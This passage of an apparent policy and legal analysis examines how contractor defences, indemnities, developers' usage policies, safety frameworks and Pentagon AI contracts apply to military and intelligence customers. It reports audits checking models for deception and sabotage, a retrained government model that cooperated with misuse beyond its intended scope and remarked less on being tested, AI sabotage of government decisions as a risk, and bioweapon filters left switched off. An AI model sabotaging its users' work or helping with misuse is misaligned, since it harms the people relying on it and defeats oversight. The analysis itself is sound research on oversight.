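A second defence protects contractors that follow government instructions. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company built dikes on the Missouri River under military orders, and the work eroded 95 acres of a landowner's property. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable for carrying out the government's will. The defence fails if the contractor exceeded its authority or if the government had no power to give the instruction.

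If an agency told Halden's engineers to delete usage logs, and someone who needed them as evidence later sued, Halden could argue that it had done exactly what the agency asked. It would not have this defence if its engineers had deleted the logs on their own initiative, or if a statute had forbidden the agency to order the deletion.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court limited the practical value of *Yearsley* by refusing to let GEO Group appeal the rejection of that defence before trial. GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado, where detainees say it forced them to work. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* reports that the trial court rejected the defence after finding that the immigration agency had not explicitly required GEO's labour policies.

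In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, the court refused to let an ICE contractor appeal before trial. Mann's *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal* explains that the ruling depended on the difference between immunity and a defence. Immunity protects a defendant from standing trial even if it broke the law, so an appeal after the trial would come too late. A defence is an argument that the defendant did nothing unlawful, and an appeals court can still accept it after the trial. Justice Elena Kagan treated *Yearsley* as a defence and added that sovereign immunity belongs to the government alone. The federal government had supported the detainees who sued its own contractor, according to FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch*.

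An AI developer that loses a *Yearsley* argument early in a case must continue through the trial, and before that it may have to hand over internal test results and messages. These documents might show what the developer knew about its model, information outsiders rarely see otherwise. But Skubisz-Gonzalez points out that confidentiality and the need for testimony from government staff can leave plaintiffs without the information to identify what went wrong. Even the contracts can be hard to get. The Intercept had to sue for the Pentagon records described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

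### Combat and the Bagram bombing

The Federal Tort Claims Act also preserves the government's immunity from claims arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime. This provision does not mention contractors, but some appeals courts had extended its logic to them. Under one version of this defence, a contractor working under military command in a war zone was protected from state tort claims even if it had disobeyed the military's instructions.

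In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended that version of the defence by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Fluor worked at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where its subcontractor had hired a man with past Taliban links. The military knew about the links and had approved him. In 2016, he blew himself up with a bomb he had built on the base, killing five people and severely injuring Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him. Army investigators held Fluor primarily responsible because it had not supervised the bomber as its contract required.

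Justice Clarence Thomas held that Hencely's suit could go ahead because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about. The majority did not decide whether the combat exception can protect contractors, but said that if it can, it does so only where the challenged action was really the military's own. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that state juries should not judge security in a war zone. He expected Fluor to blame the military at trial for clearing the bomber, which would draw commanders and sensitive documents into the case.

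Alito's concern is realistic, but the majority's rule suits AI well. Suppose officers approve Halden's model for a targeting system and set the confidence threshold for flagging a vehicle. The system flags an ambulance, and a strike kills the crew. A claim that the threshold was too low would challenge the military's decision and would probably fail. But if the contract required Halden to test every update, and Halden skipped the test that would have caught the error, the military's approval of the model would not excuse Halden.

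Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that plaintiffs must now show a gap between what the government wanted and what the company did. Clear safety terms in a contract therefore help victims as well as the agency. Such a gap is harder to find when the contract has few terms on testing or monitoring, although state law may still impose a duty of care on matters the contract does not cover.

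*Hencely* also weakens the claim that the Constitution would exempt developers from state AI laws even without a clause like SB 53's. The majority repeated that states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as other companies unless a statute provides otherwise.

Foreign victims may also be able to sue contractors under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in US courts over certain violations of international law. Koesters and Lemons discuss a 2026 appeals court decision under the statute, *Al Shimari v. CACI*, which allowed a defence contractor to be held liable for conspiracy based on its military customer's actions. They suggest similar claims could follow from AI targeting or autonomous weapons, but nobody has yet tested this.

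### Indemnities and the SAFETY Act

The government can also agree to pay damages that a contractor owes. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the President authorise unusual contract terms that help national defence. Under the procurement rules that implement it, an agency can indemnify a contractor against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks that its insurance does not cover. The contract has to define those risks, and a senior official has to approve the indemnity. The indemnity does not cover harm caused by the wilful misconduct or bad faith of the contractor's top managers.

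An indemnity is better for victims than the *Boyle* defence, because they keep their claim and the Treasury pays. But it can weaken the developer's reason to be careful, since ordinary negligence would no longer cost it much. Before granting one, an agency would have to accept that a frontier model is unusually hazardous, which seems plausible for Halden's biodefence version but far-fetched for an office assistant. *Hencely* leaves contractors with more of the risk, which gives them a reason to ask for indemnities more often.

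The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology and applies only to claims that arise from an act of terrorism. It offers two levels of protection:

- **Designation** by the Department of Homeland Security limits the seller's liability to an amount of insurance set by the department, and rules out punitive damages.
- **Certification** adds a presumption that the government contractor defence applies. A plaintiff can defeat it only by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with wilful misconduct when it gave the department information.

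To certify a product, the department must review its design and conclude that it performs as intended and is safe to use, which is more scrutiny than *Boyle* guarantees. A general chatbot would have trouble qualifying, because the technology must serve the specific purpose of preventing or detecting terrorism or limiting the harm from it. A version of Halden's model that screens orders for synthetic DNA might qualify. If it did, certification would protect Halden even when it sold that version to private laboratories, so this contractor defence does not depend on having a government customer.

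## How far companies' voluntary commitments cover government customers

A developer can apply its safety commitments to military customers without legislation or a court ruling, and it can make exceptions just as easily. Most of these commitments are in usage policies, which limit what customers do, or in safety frameworks, which govern the developer's own testing and safeguards.

Exceptions to usage policies and exceptions to safety frameworks have different effects, though people often treat the policies and frameworks as one set of "guardrails". An exception to a usage policy might let an intelligence agency analyse foreign messages, which is its job. An exception to a safety framework might let the developer deliver a model without testing whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers have openly announced exceptions to their usage policies. Their safety frameworks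 mostly have no special rule for government customers, but some of the duties in them depend on public release, and a model built for agencies may never be released publicly.

### Anthropic's exceptions for selected agencies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from using Claude to develop weapons or targeting software, for battlefield management or predictive policing, or to identify content for a government to censor. It applies to direct customers and to people who use Claude through a cloud provider or another company's product.

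Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also lets the company sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its limits to the customer's mission and legal powers. The only condition is that the contract's own limits and the available safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". An earlier version of the policy contained the same clause. Under it, Anthropic could make an exception for any prohibited use, including weapons development, and the clause does not require the company to publish the exceptions or name the agencies. The policy does not offer adapted limits to private customers, though some can apply for programmes that adjust the automatic filters for cybersecurity or life-science work.

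The first exceptions were fairly narrow. Anthropic's June 2024 post *Expanding access to Claude for government* said that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity. The bans on weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to those agencies. Domestic surveillance also remained restricted, according to a source quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*.

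The clause would have allowed much broader exceptions than these, so the limits depended on what Anthropic was willing to sign and had to be negotiated with each agency. Negotiations with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) recounts.

### What Anthropic has published about Claude Gov

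Anthropic built separate models for government customers. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) says these models refuse less often when handling classified material and are available only to people in classified environments. It also says they underwent "the same rigorous safety testing" as Anthropic's other models.

Anthropic published no alignment results for its Claude Gov models until February 2026, eight months after it announced them. Alignment tests look for signs that a model would deceive its users, sabotage their work or otherwise act against their intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the main Claude Gov model of the time, a version of the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had lightly retrained to refuse fewer requests.

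The assessment used only an automated audit, in which one AI model plays the part of a user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic calls such assessments lightweight. It found four differences from the commercial model, or the lack of one:

- Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with requests that would normally count as misuse, in some cases beyond the kinds that Anthropic had meant to allow.
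- Measures of deception and sabotage changed little or not at all.
- Many measures of the model's character got slightly worse but stayed within the range of earlier Claude models.
- The model remarked less often that it might be in a test.

Anthropic justifies the lighter testing by pointing out that it had already assessed Sonnet 4.5 in full, so evidence about that model's abilities and training should carry over. This is convincing for abilities, which a little retraining rarely changes much, but less so for behaviour. Anthropic warns in the same report that small amounts of retraining can significantly affect alignment, and the first finding above is an example of retraining that had wider effects than its designers intended.

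Anthropic did not pursue the misuse finding in that chapter because its subject was sabotage. Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, where misuse is the main concern, focuses on two commercial models. The published evidence is therefore better on whether Claude Gov might sabotage an agency's work than on what an agency's staff could do with it.

According to an inventory at the end of the report, the models run on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, every user has at least a Secret clearance, and Anthropic does not currently monitor the models' use. The inventory lists the alignment of Claude Gov versions not based on Sonnet 4.5 as "unknown".

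Security clearances are a safeguard against a lone employee who wants to make a weapon, but they don't stop an agency from deciding to use the model in ways its contract forbids, because the people who carry out that decision have clearances too.

A failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows why monitoring matters even for vetted users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a software setting switched off the biological weapons filters and the logging of flagged messages for about 50,000 outside contractors over eleven months. After discovering this, Anthropic ran another model over everything the contractors had typed, and staff read the suspicious conversations that did not come from deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could make that check because it still had the transcripts,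 but on a classified network only the agency could do so.

Anthropic has been more open about another model with reduced safeguards. Its system card (a published report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes the two as configurations of one model (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 is for general use. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and goes to selected organisations such as the US government, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. A developer can therefore give an agency a less restricted model and still publish a system card that covers it, at least when the model is not built for secret work.

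Claude Gov is also outside the stated scope of Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses in training to explain how its models should behave and why. The January 2026 version covers only general-access models. Claude Gov presumably behaves mostly like the commercial model it is based on, but the public can't learn from the constitution which principles Anthropic keeps for specialised models and which it changes.

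### The scope of the Responsible Scaling Policy

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains no exception for government customers. The policy, which is the company's safety framework for catastrophic risks, mentions the risk that AI systems might sabotage the work of organisations that rely heavily on them. Anthropic expects that this risk could eventually apply to systems inside governments.

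The policy's main product is a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all "publicly deployed" models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described. A model that runs only on classified networks does not clearly belong to either group, because the public cannot use it and Anthropic's staff do not. Anthropic may include other models voluntarily, but doing so does not extend its commitments to them. On the most natural reading, the company could leave Claude Gov out of a future report without breaking its policy.

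If Halden, the invented developer with the Army contract, had adopted the same policy, its biodefence version would probably fall into this gap. Halden could also cite the contract to justify redacting information from a report that did cover the model, because Anthropic's policy allows redactions to comply with national security restrictions or with "contractual obligations with third parties". The company must disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason, which is more than California's contract clause requires.

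Outside review might not fill the gap. Anthropic has to commission it only when a report covers models that can largely automate AI research and its redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also ask for a review, but The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not done so. Reviewers may not publish national security information.

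No one at Anthropic has an express power to exempt a government from the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest, since that officer checks major contracts for consistency with the policy and makes "judgment calls" on what it means. To change the text, the chief executive and the officer must propose the change and the board must approve it. Anthropic has made large changes this way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has declined to promise that it would pause regardless of what its competitors do.

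Earlier versions also set different requirements for trusted customers. The October 2024 version required ordinary public access to pass intensive attack testing, but for "sufficiently trusted users" it accepted a combination of access controls and monitoring. In the accompanying plans, Anthropic (2026) said that vetting a partner could compensate for weaker filters. This is a sensible way to serve a biodefence laboratory, but it requires both access controls and monitoring, and Claude Gov had only the access controls on Anthropic's side. The agencies may well have monitored their own staff, but Anthropic would then have to rely on them to report their own misuse.

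Anthropic's account of what would invalidate its February report has the same weakness, because Anthropic might not learn that one of the invalidating events had occurred. That event is credible evidence that a major government relies on a language model heavily enough for it to shape high-stakes decisions. The report ranks governments second only to AI developers as a source of the remaining sabotage risk, yet Anthropic concedes that it has limited visibility into how they use its models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) shows that the August report still listed undermined government decisions among eight routes to catastrophe.

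Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and where it differs from SB 53's requirements, the company complies with the law through separate documents. California can therefore enforce only the promises that appear in the framework Anthropic publishes under that law.

### OpenAI's ban on military use and its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company replaced the ban with a general rule against harming people, which still prohibited developing or using weapons. OpenAI said that broad principles were easier to apply and that some national security work, such as the security tools it was building with the military research agency DARPA, fitted its mission. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, said in the Intercept that the old text had plainly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with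 the law.

A ban on harm is harder to check than a ban on a type of customer, because the company must decide whether, for example, a logistics tool for an artillery unit counts as harmful. Wording about legality leaves similar room for judgment. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" may not cover surveillance that the law permits. In June 2025 OpenAI began offering agencies custom national security models on a limited basis, and in October it added a rule that customers need its review and approval for national security or intelligence purposes.

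The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It has no separate rule for governments. It applies to frontier models that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, and to changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model that make the earlier safety reports inapplicable. Delivery to an agency is an external deployment, so a new frontier model for the Pentagon should be covered. It is less clear whether the framework covers a commercial model that OpenAI retrained to refuse less, because someone has to decide whether the earlier reports still apply.

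OpenAI's framework lets safeguards depend partly on how far the company trusts the users, which could justify lighter filters for an agency. An agency cannot waive the tests by itself, because OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions after an internal safety group gives its recommendations, and a committee of the board can overrule the leadership. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", with redactions where necessary, but the public might not find out whether it treated a classified version as a major deployment.

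### Google's weapons pledge and its Frontier Safety Framework

After staff protested against its work on Maven, then a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google pledged in 2018 not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge did not exclude military customers, and Google said at the time that it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas.

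Google removed its list of forbidden AI applications on 4 February 2025. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, and a senior colleague, James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch said the reversal showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Under its usage policy for generative AI, Google can also make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

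Google published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework on the same day, expanding its rules on testing as it withdrew a limit on use. That version required a safety review before a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability became generally available. Read literally, this requirement would not have covered a model that Google supplied to a single agency. The September 2025 version describes the reviews as coming before "external launches", which fits a private delivery much better. Neither version exempts governments, and under both, a body inside Google decides whether the safety argument is good enough.

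The wording may matter less for Google than for Anthropic if agencies mostly receive the same model as everyone else, because the tests of the commercial model would then largely apply. Google presented Gemini for Government, launched in August 2025, as a package of its existing models and cloud services. The commercial tests would still not show how agencies use the model.

### Open models at Meta and tiered access at xAI

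Meta's Llama models have downloadable weights and a usage policy that bans military, warfare and espionage applications. In November 2024 Meta left the ban in place but announced an exemption for US defence and national security agencies and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It soon extended the exemption to close US allies. Meta argued that American open models should become the global standard before Chinese ones did.

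Because customers can download the weights, an agency can retrain Llama and run it on a classified network without Meta's help. On the same day as Meta's exception for the military, Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, announced Defense Llama, a version trained on military doctrine and the laws of war. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covers the risks of cyberattacks and of chemical and biological weapons. It governs whether Meta should develop and release a model, but it cannot govern what a contractor does to the weights afterwards. The same limit applies to every customer of an open model, so the gap would exist even if Meta had never made the exception.

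xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had less to waive. Its acceptable use policy bans help with weapons of mass destruction and serious harm to people, but has no general ban on military work. In July 2025 it launched Grok for Government, which offers agencies custom models for national security and access in classified settings.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 comes closest to a government exception. Under it, xAI might make the full functionality of future systems available only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. This limits who gets access to an ability but does not excuse xAI from testing for it. Restricting a dangerous ability to a few responsible users can be safer than offering it to everyone. But the framework treats being a government agency as a reason for trust, without setting out what an agency must do to earn it.

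| Developer and framework | How a government can get looser limits on use | Government models under the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A contract that Anthropic considers adequate | No exemption, but mandatory Risk Reports may not reach them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI's approval of a national security use | No separate rule; external deployment of frontier models is covered |
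| Google, September 2025 | An exception that Google grants for public benefit | No separate rule; Google reviews models before external launches |
| Meta, February 2025 | Meta's permission for chosen countries and contractors | Meta's own release decisions are covered, but not later retraining |
| xAI, August 2025 | No general military ban to waive | Agencies may receive fuller functionality |

### The case for exceptions

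A developer that wants to sell to an intelligence agency has to make some exception to its commercial usage policy. Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent, for example, would rule out most foreign intelligence work. Companies also give a political reason for selling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it existentially important to use AI to defend democracies against autocratic adversaries (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). Google and Meta have made similar arguments.

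This supports serving democratic governments, but critics mainly object to how companies decide the terms. OpenAI and Google removed public limits they had written themselves, and no customer or citizen could hold them to the old text. Anthropic's method has the advantage of keeping the general ban and requiring a contract for each exception. Its drawback is that outsiders can read the ban but usually not the exceptions.

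Safety frameworks have a similar weakness even where no government is involved. In a commentary on Anthropic's August report, thezvi welcomes its candour but no longer takes such documents literally. If a model crosses a risk threshold in a way that looks harmless, thezvi expects the developer to rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. A large government customer would add to the pressure to do so. However, Anthropic's staff can report breaches of its policy anonymously, and the company commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures.

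### The White House and Seoul commitments

Two sets of promises each apply to several developers. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta but not xAI, agreed to commitments that the Biden White House had negotiated. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to share information about risks with governments and one another.

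The commitments have no exception for government customers, but they cover only models more powerful than those available in mid-2023. The companies promised to publish reports on a model's abilities and limitations only for significant public releases, so a company supplying a model for a classified network would have to secure its weights but not publish a report. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. It is unclear from the text whether a state law such as SB 53 would end them.

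The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including all five developers, accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, go further. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, to assess the risks of frontier models before deployment and throughout their use, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those thresholds. These commitments do not depend on who the customer is, so a developer that skipped the assessment for an army's model would break them. But they have no enforcement procedure, and each company sets its own thresholds.

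The signatories may withhold information from the public where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should still share the details with trusted parties, including their home governments, which gives an outside body a chance to notice a problem with a commercial model. When the home government is also the buyer, whether this provides an independent check depends on which office receives the information. If the Commerce Department's AI testers received a report on a model ordered by the Army, people outside the Army could assess it, but a report sent only to the Army would add no independent check.

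## What the US government's AI contracts require

A developer's usage policy limits a government customer only as far as the contract allows, and the US military's contracts for frontier models are mostly secret. The best evidence comes from contract documents that the news outlet The Intercept obtained by suing the Pentagon, and from a few clauses that OpenAI published. Most of what outsiders know about Google's and xAI's contracts comes from leaks.

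### The July 2025 prototype agreements

The Pentagon's AI office signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Biddle describes more than 400 pages of these agreements and their amendments, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for work ranging from logistics to combat.

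Much of the text sets up an exchange of information. The developers tell the Pentagon how well their models perform and how the technology is likely to develop, and comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they may receive test data for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats. Google also agreed to brief officials on how US adversaries use AI and to teach seminars on deploying AI responsibly.

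All four companies must also provide the Pentagon with "risk forecasting", which means predicting the dangers their next models or features might create, so that the department can avoid surprises and reduce the risks. Their engineers and policy experts must take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a simulated crisis. Participants might have to decide what a headquarters should do after a model misreads an intelligence report.

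These duties resemble the risk assessments in SB 53, but the results go to the customer rather than the public. Biddle describes no requirement that a developer hold back a model because of a bad forecast. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She says their forecasts so far offer little evidence and are skewed towards speculative dangers that suit the companies.

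That is a good reason to add independent assessment, though a developer will often know about flaws that an outsider would take months to find. A written forecast could also matter in court. Under *Boyle*, a contractor keeps its defence only if it told the government about the dangers it knew of. A candid forecast would help a developer prove that it gave this warning, and victims could use a forecast that left out a known flaw as evidence that it did not.

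Later amendments added more work, but the government redacted the descriptions. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which extended its agreement to classified networks, lets the company's engineers work inside military units, including the commands that run operations abroad. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents from Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight role, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements.

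### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents is modification P00003 to OpenAI's agreement. Under it, OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to the modification.

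OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed version leaves it out. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing on the document marks it as a draft.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the paper was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the paper was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson then said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

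The Pentagon does not appear to have released the correct version, so the dispute is unresolved. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would be true even if an earlier signed version, since replaced, had contained the phrase. The paper from 6 February shows that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003, but not which one. The amendment of 27 February keeps the heading about mission models, but the government redacted everything under it.

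It is also unclear what the phrase would have required. Khlaaf takes it to mean few or no safeguards. A milder reading is that the model should stop refusing ordinary military questions, such as which bridge a column of tanks should cross. The paper gives no target number and does not specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove. Anthropic's experience with Claude Gov suggests that the milder aim is hard to achieve without side effects, because that model began to cooperate with kinds of misuse Anthropic had not meant to allow.

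Even if OpenAI removed the phrase, the draft shows that the Pentagon wanted the model to behave differently. A contract that only widens the permitted uses would leave the model's refusals in place.

### The "any lawful use" directive

The contract changes of early 2026 followed a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. It set out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He told its acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July.

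The order has no exception for particular kinds of work or levels of secrecy. It covers any contract "through which" the department buys AI services, so it probably also applies to contracts with integrators such as Palantir. If the developer's private agreement with the integrator still limits how the AI can be used, the integrator would have promised the Pentagon more than it was entitled to supply.

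Hegseth also wants the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and his memorandum makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A developer that wants more than a month to prepare safeguards for military use could lose business, although its obligations under California and EU law stay the same.

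A memorandum alone cannot change a signed contract, so the Pentagon had to renegotiate. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in March that the department had agreed to bar the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to give up those limits, and the Pentagon then moved to exclude it from defence work.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

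xAI was the first to accept the new standard for classified systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that it agreed to "all lawful use" in February and that officials insisted on the same from Google and OpenAI. OpenAI signed on 27 February and published some of its wording the next day. Google followed in April, in a deal that the technology news site The Information first reported.

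| Term | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The system "should not" serve them, including for target selection, without appropriate human oversight | No public terms |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | The system "should not" serve domestic mass surveillance, perhaps with the same oversight exception | No public terms |
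| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps full discretion | Google must help adjust them when the government asks | No public terms |
| Response to misuse | OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it | No veto over lawful government decisions | No public terms |
| Evidence | Clauses and explanations that OpenAI published | Press reports based on leaks | A defence official's confirmation to Axios |

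**Autonomous weapons.** The limit in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it forbids only what another rule already forbids. Warren has pointed out that no US law bans lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can change it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept with its lawsuit, concluded that the clause does not constrain the department.

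OpenAI relies more on its technical setup, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, not in the cloud. That makes sense for a drone out of radio contact, but a model in a data centre could still pick targets for a weapon that other software steers. Google's clause expressly covers target selection, although its wording is weaker in other respects.

**Surveillance.** The first version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, and otherwise required the Pentagon to follow existing surveillance law. On 2 March the company announced an addition under which the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the new text, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data it has bought. This goes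 further than existing law, which lets federal agencies buy and analyse such data without a warrant.

Critics still see ways around it. Warren's March letter warns that "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for data that an agency says it collected incidentally. Zvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, quotes a more detailed reading by Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, who imagined how an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer would interpret the text:

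- "Surveillance" could have the technical meaning it has in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the clause cites. That meaning concerns intercepted communications, so searching purchased location records would not count.
- "Tracking" and "monitoring" could mean following someone over time. A single query for everyone who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York would then be allowed.
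- "The Department understands" could be weaker than a plain statement that the clause prohibits something.

Carson nevertheless calls the new wording an improvement if officials apply it in good faith. The argument that using purchased data can never count as surveillance is also obviously weak, because the clause's express mention of such data would then make little sense. The argument that a single query is not "monitoring" is harder to answer. A definition of "monitoring" that included one-off searches of bulk data would have ruled it out.

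Google's wording is looser. The reported clause, quoted by PYMNTS, lists domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as things the system "should not" be used for, and ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" usually expresses an expectation rather than a duty, which would call for "shall not". The oversight condition could also apply to both uses, in which case mass surveillance with a human supervisor would be acceptable. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

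Control over safety filters may be the most important difference between the two deals. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post describes Google's duty to help adjust its safety settings and filters. OpenAI says that it keeps control of its own filters and will not supply models without safety training. If both accounts are right, OpenAI can block a use that it thinks crosses one of its limits, while Google has to loosen such a block when asked.

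However, OpenAI's control over its filters appears only in its own description of the deal, not in the clauses it published. The redacted "System Oversight" section may contain it. If it doesn't, the Pentagon could argue that a filter that blocks lawful requests violates the "all lawful purposes" term. Zvi reports, partly from unnamed sources, that both sides of the Anthropic dispute believed the phrase would rule out such filters, which would explain why they fought so hard over it. OpenAI could reply that its contract also requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", though the published text doesn't specify whose protocols these are.

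**Changes in the law.** OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not gain new rights by relaxing them later. The published wording supports this for Directive 3000.09, which it cites with the date January 2023, but it gives no date for the surveillance statutes or for Executive Order 12333, the presidential order on intelligence work. Zvi reports that almost all the lawyers who commented on OpenAI's claim thought it was mistaken.

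OpenAI also claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. Zvi disputes this because Anthropic's contract explicitly stated its two prohibitions, and Claude Gov came with refusals, filters and on-site engineers. But Zvi's claim that these engineers could monitor queries is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's February risk report, which lists no monitoring by the company. OpenAI may have stronger technical controls and Anthropic stronger contractual limits, but outsiders can't compare the full contracts.

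### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on networks that handle secret and more highly classified information. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. It is unclear from the announcement whether "operational" narrows the permission or the phrase just restates the January standard.

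According to a Pentagon spokesperson cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some companies were under contract and others were still finalising the details of their deals. The Pentagon did not announce prices or say when each model would be available.

The Pentagon's Emil Michael presented the agreements as a way to avoid relying on one supplier. They also reduce each supplier's bargaining power. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that a military with several models can more easily ignore any one developer's usage policy, so the effective limits come from the government's own contract terms and network rules. Michael also said that some of the suppliers offer open models. If the Pentagon runs an open model on its own servers, the developer can't filter its use or withdraw access.

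Even some members of Congress have not seen the full terms. In a second letter to Hegseth, dated 6 July, Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed little beyond the phrase about lawful use. She requested the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower terms than it offered Anthropic, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, but the reports on Google's filters suggest that the companies did not all get the same contract.

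### Lawful use and named prohibitions

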